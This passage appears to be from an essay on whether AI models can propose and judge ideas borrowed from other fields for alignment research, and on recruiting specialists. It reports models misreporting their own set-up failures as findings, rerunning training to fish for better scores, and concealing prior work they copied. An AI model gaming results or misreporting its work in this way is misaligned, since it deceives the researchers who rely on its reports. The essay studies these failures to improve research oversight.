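All of this assumes that a trial eventually separates the good ideas from the bad. An imported conceptual idea may never get such a trial, and then the 20 or so bad ideas stay in use alongside the good ones. So the same judge can be quite useful for imported empirical ideas but dangerous for conceptual ones.

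### Models as researchers and as judges

Models could in principle supply the missing judgement as well as the ideas. Epoch AI, which studies AI progress, has tested models on the kind of research its own staff do. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an October round in which six models attempted 11 tasks, once each and without human help. The models did worst on tasks that need broad judgement, such as designing informative experiments and interpreting results.

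*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment that GPT-6 Astra ran on other models. Astra allowed the models too little text for their answers, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. An agent testing an imported idea could just as easily mistake a fault in its set-up for evidence about the idea.

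*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that in November, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% against Epoch's standard for employees and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. None of the six models tested met the standard on any task, though two Claude models did as well as a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work. If that preference extends to proposals, a model screening imported ideas will tend to favour its own over a specialist's.

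Reusing earlier work is harmless if the model discloses it, but models often don't. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU hours each to invent a training technique as good as one in a paper they had never seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the paper's improvement, apparently by copying earlier methods, and Fable 5 achieved none. Both reran almost identical training until chance produced a better score, and Fable 5's notes describe the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Both described their methods in detail but barely mentioned the work they had drawn on.

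Results from other tests are more mixed. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) reports that the newest models design better studies than those in a leading political scientist's published work, but mostly fail to pick better questions. It also mentions broader analyses in which AI systems now direct their own experiments better than human experts. If both results hold, models may soon be better at testing imported ideas than at choosing which ones to test.

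In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) had six models write more than 90,000 proposals from research published by 2025, then compared the proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the researchers' broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches. But an idea that the whole field has missed would count as a failure in this test, as it would in the forecasting test by Artiles and colleagues.

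AI reviewers may also look for the wrong things. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites a study in which models writing reviews paid too much attention to technical validity and too little to novelty, compared with expert reviewers. Such a reviewer would probably pass the deductible proposal, which has no technical errors but offers nothing new.

### What a cheap experiment can settle

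The best reply to all this is that researchers can often test an import instead of judging it by reading. The Stanford projects took about a hundred hours each because people did the work. Anthropic's agents trained and scored a small model in about half an hour. At that rate, they could try all 23 accepted imports in a day on one graphics processor, or all 200 in under five days. Trying all 200 would make the judge unnecessary for any import that can be tested this way.

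Good ideas that still need adapting will also fail a quick trial. A good score is not conclusive either, since one of the agents' methods produced no improvement on a production model, and methods chosen for being surprising had mixed results in audits.

Researchers can learn more from an experiment that would come out differently if the analogy were false. If holding back part of a model's reward works for the same reason as holding back part of a builder's payment, it should reduce only the faults that appear before the withheld part is due. A researcher could plant some faults that show up early and others that show up late, and see which the model stops producing. If both kinds become equally rare, the method may be useful, but the builder's contract does not explain why, and researchers would have no good reason to rely on the rest of contract theory to predict the method's other effects.

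Bowkis and colleagues suggest a way to study this kind of judgment. Some tasks are easy for an expert to supervise and hard for anyone else, so the expert's verdict can serve as the answer key. For imported ideas, a control engineer could mark 50 proposals that borrow from control theory and explain the flaws in the bad ones. Alignment researchers would then try to find the same flaws, some unaided and others with help from a model. This would replace the invented 90% and 10% with measured rates, at least for errors about the source field. For errors in the comparison between the two fields, the answer key would have to come from someone who knows both.

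### Recruiting specialists instead

If specialists have to check imported ideas anyway, alignment researchers could also ask them for ideas. The UK AI Security Institute, where Bowkis and colleagues work, is trying this through the Alignment Project, a fund it launched in July 2025 with more than £15 million. The project's research agenda has sections on complexity theory, economics and game theory, cognitive science, learning theory, and information theory and cryptography, as well as machine learning subjects such as interpretability. Each section describes alignment problems in terms that people in that discipline can work with. For example, complexity theorists have studied since the 1980s how a checker with little computing power can verify claims made by a much more powerful system, which is close to the problem of supervising an AI system more capable than its supervisor.

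Specialists have advantages that a prompt can't easily reproduce. They know about conditions that textbooks mention only in passing and failed attempts that were never published. They can also work on an idea for a year, which matters if most of the effort goes into adapting it. Other researchers also have a reason to listen to them.

Human specialists are also slow and expensive, and each covers one field. A game theorist tends to frame problems as games and has no particular reason to notice when an immunologist has a better answer. A funder also has to choose the disciplines in advance, as the Alignment Project did, so it will mostly hear from fields that somebody already considered relevant. A model can try ideas from every field for a few dollars, including fields no funder would think to invite.

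One could test whether a model produces the same ideas as specialists from several other fields by giving both the same ten alignment problems. The specialists would first get a week's introduction to alignment, and the model would be given the name of each field. Reviewers who didn't know the source of the ideas would then compare the lists. If the model's list included most of the specialists' ideas, the specialists would be worth recruiting mainly as judges. If it lacked their best ideas, that would suggest the model had learned only the simple version of their field. Nobody seems to have run this comparison. Anthropic compared its agents' ideas with those of 28 people, but they were all alignment researchers.

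The two approaches also work together at modest cost. Reviewers in the Stanford study spent an average of 52.5 minutes on each finished project. At that pace, a specialist in each of the 22 fields could read the 100 proposals that draw on their field in about two working weeks, and at $50 a review all 2,200 would cost $110,000. That is a small fraction of the Alignment Project's budget, though it pays for a review of only the half of each proposal that the specialist understands. An alignment researcher would still have to read at least the proposals that pass, preferably in the same room as the specialist.

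Specialists who read a model's proposals first may think of fewer ideas of their own. Gick and Holyoak's students offered about half as many other solutions when they had the fortress story in front of them. An organiser should therefore collect the specialists' ideas before showing them the model's list.
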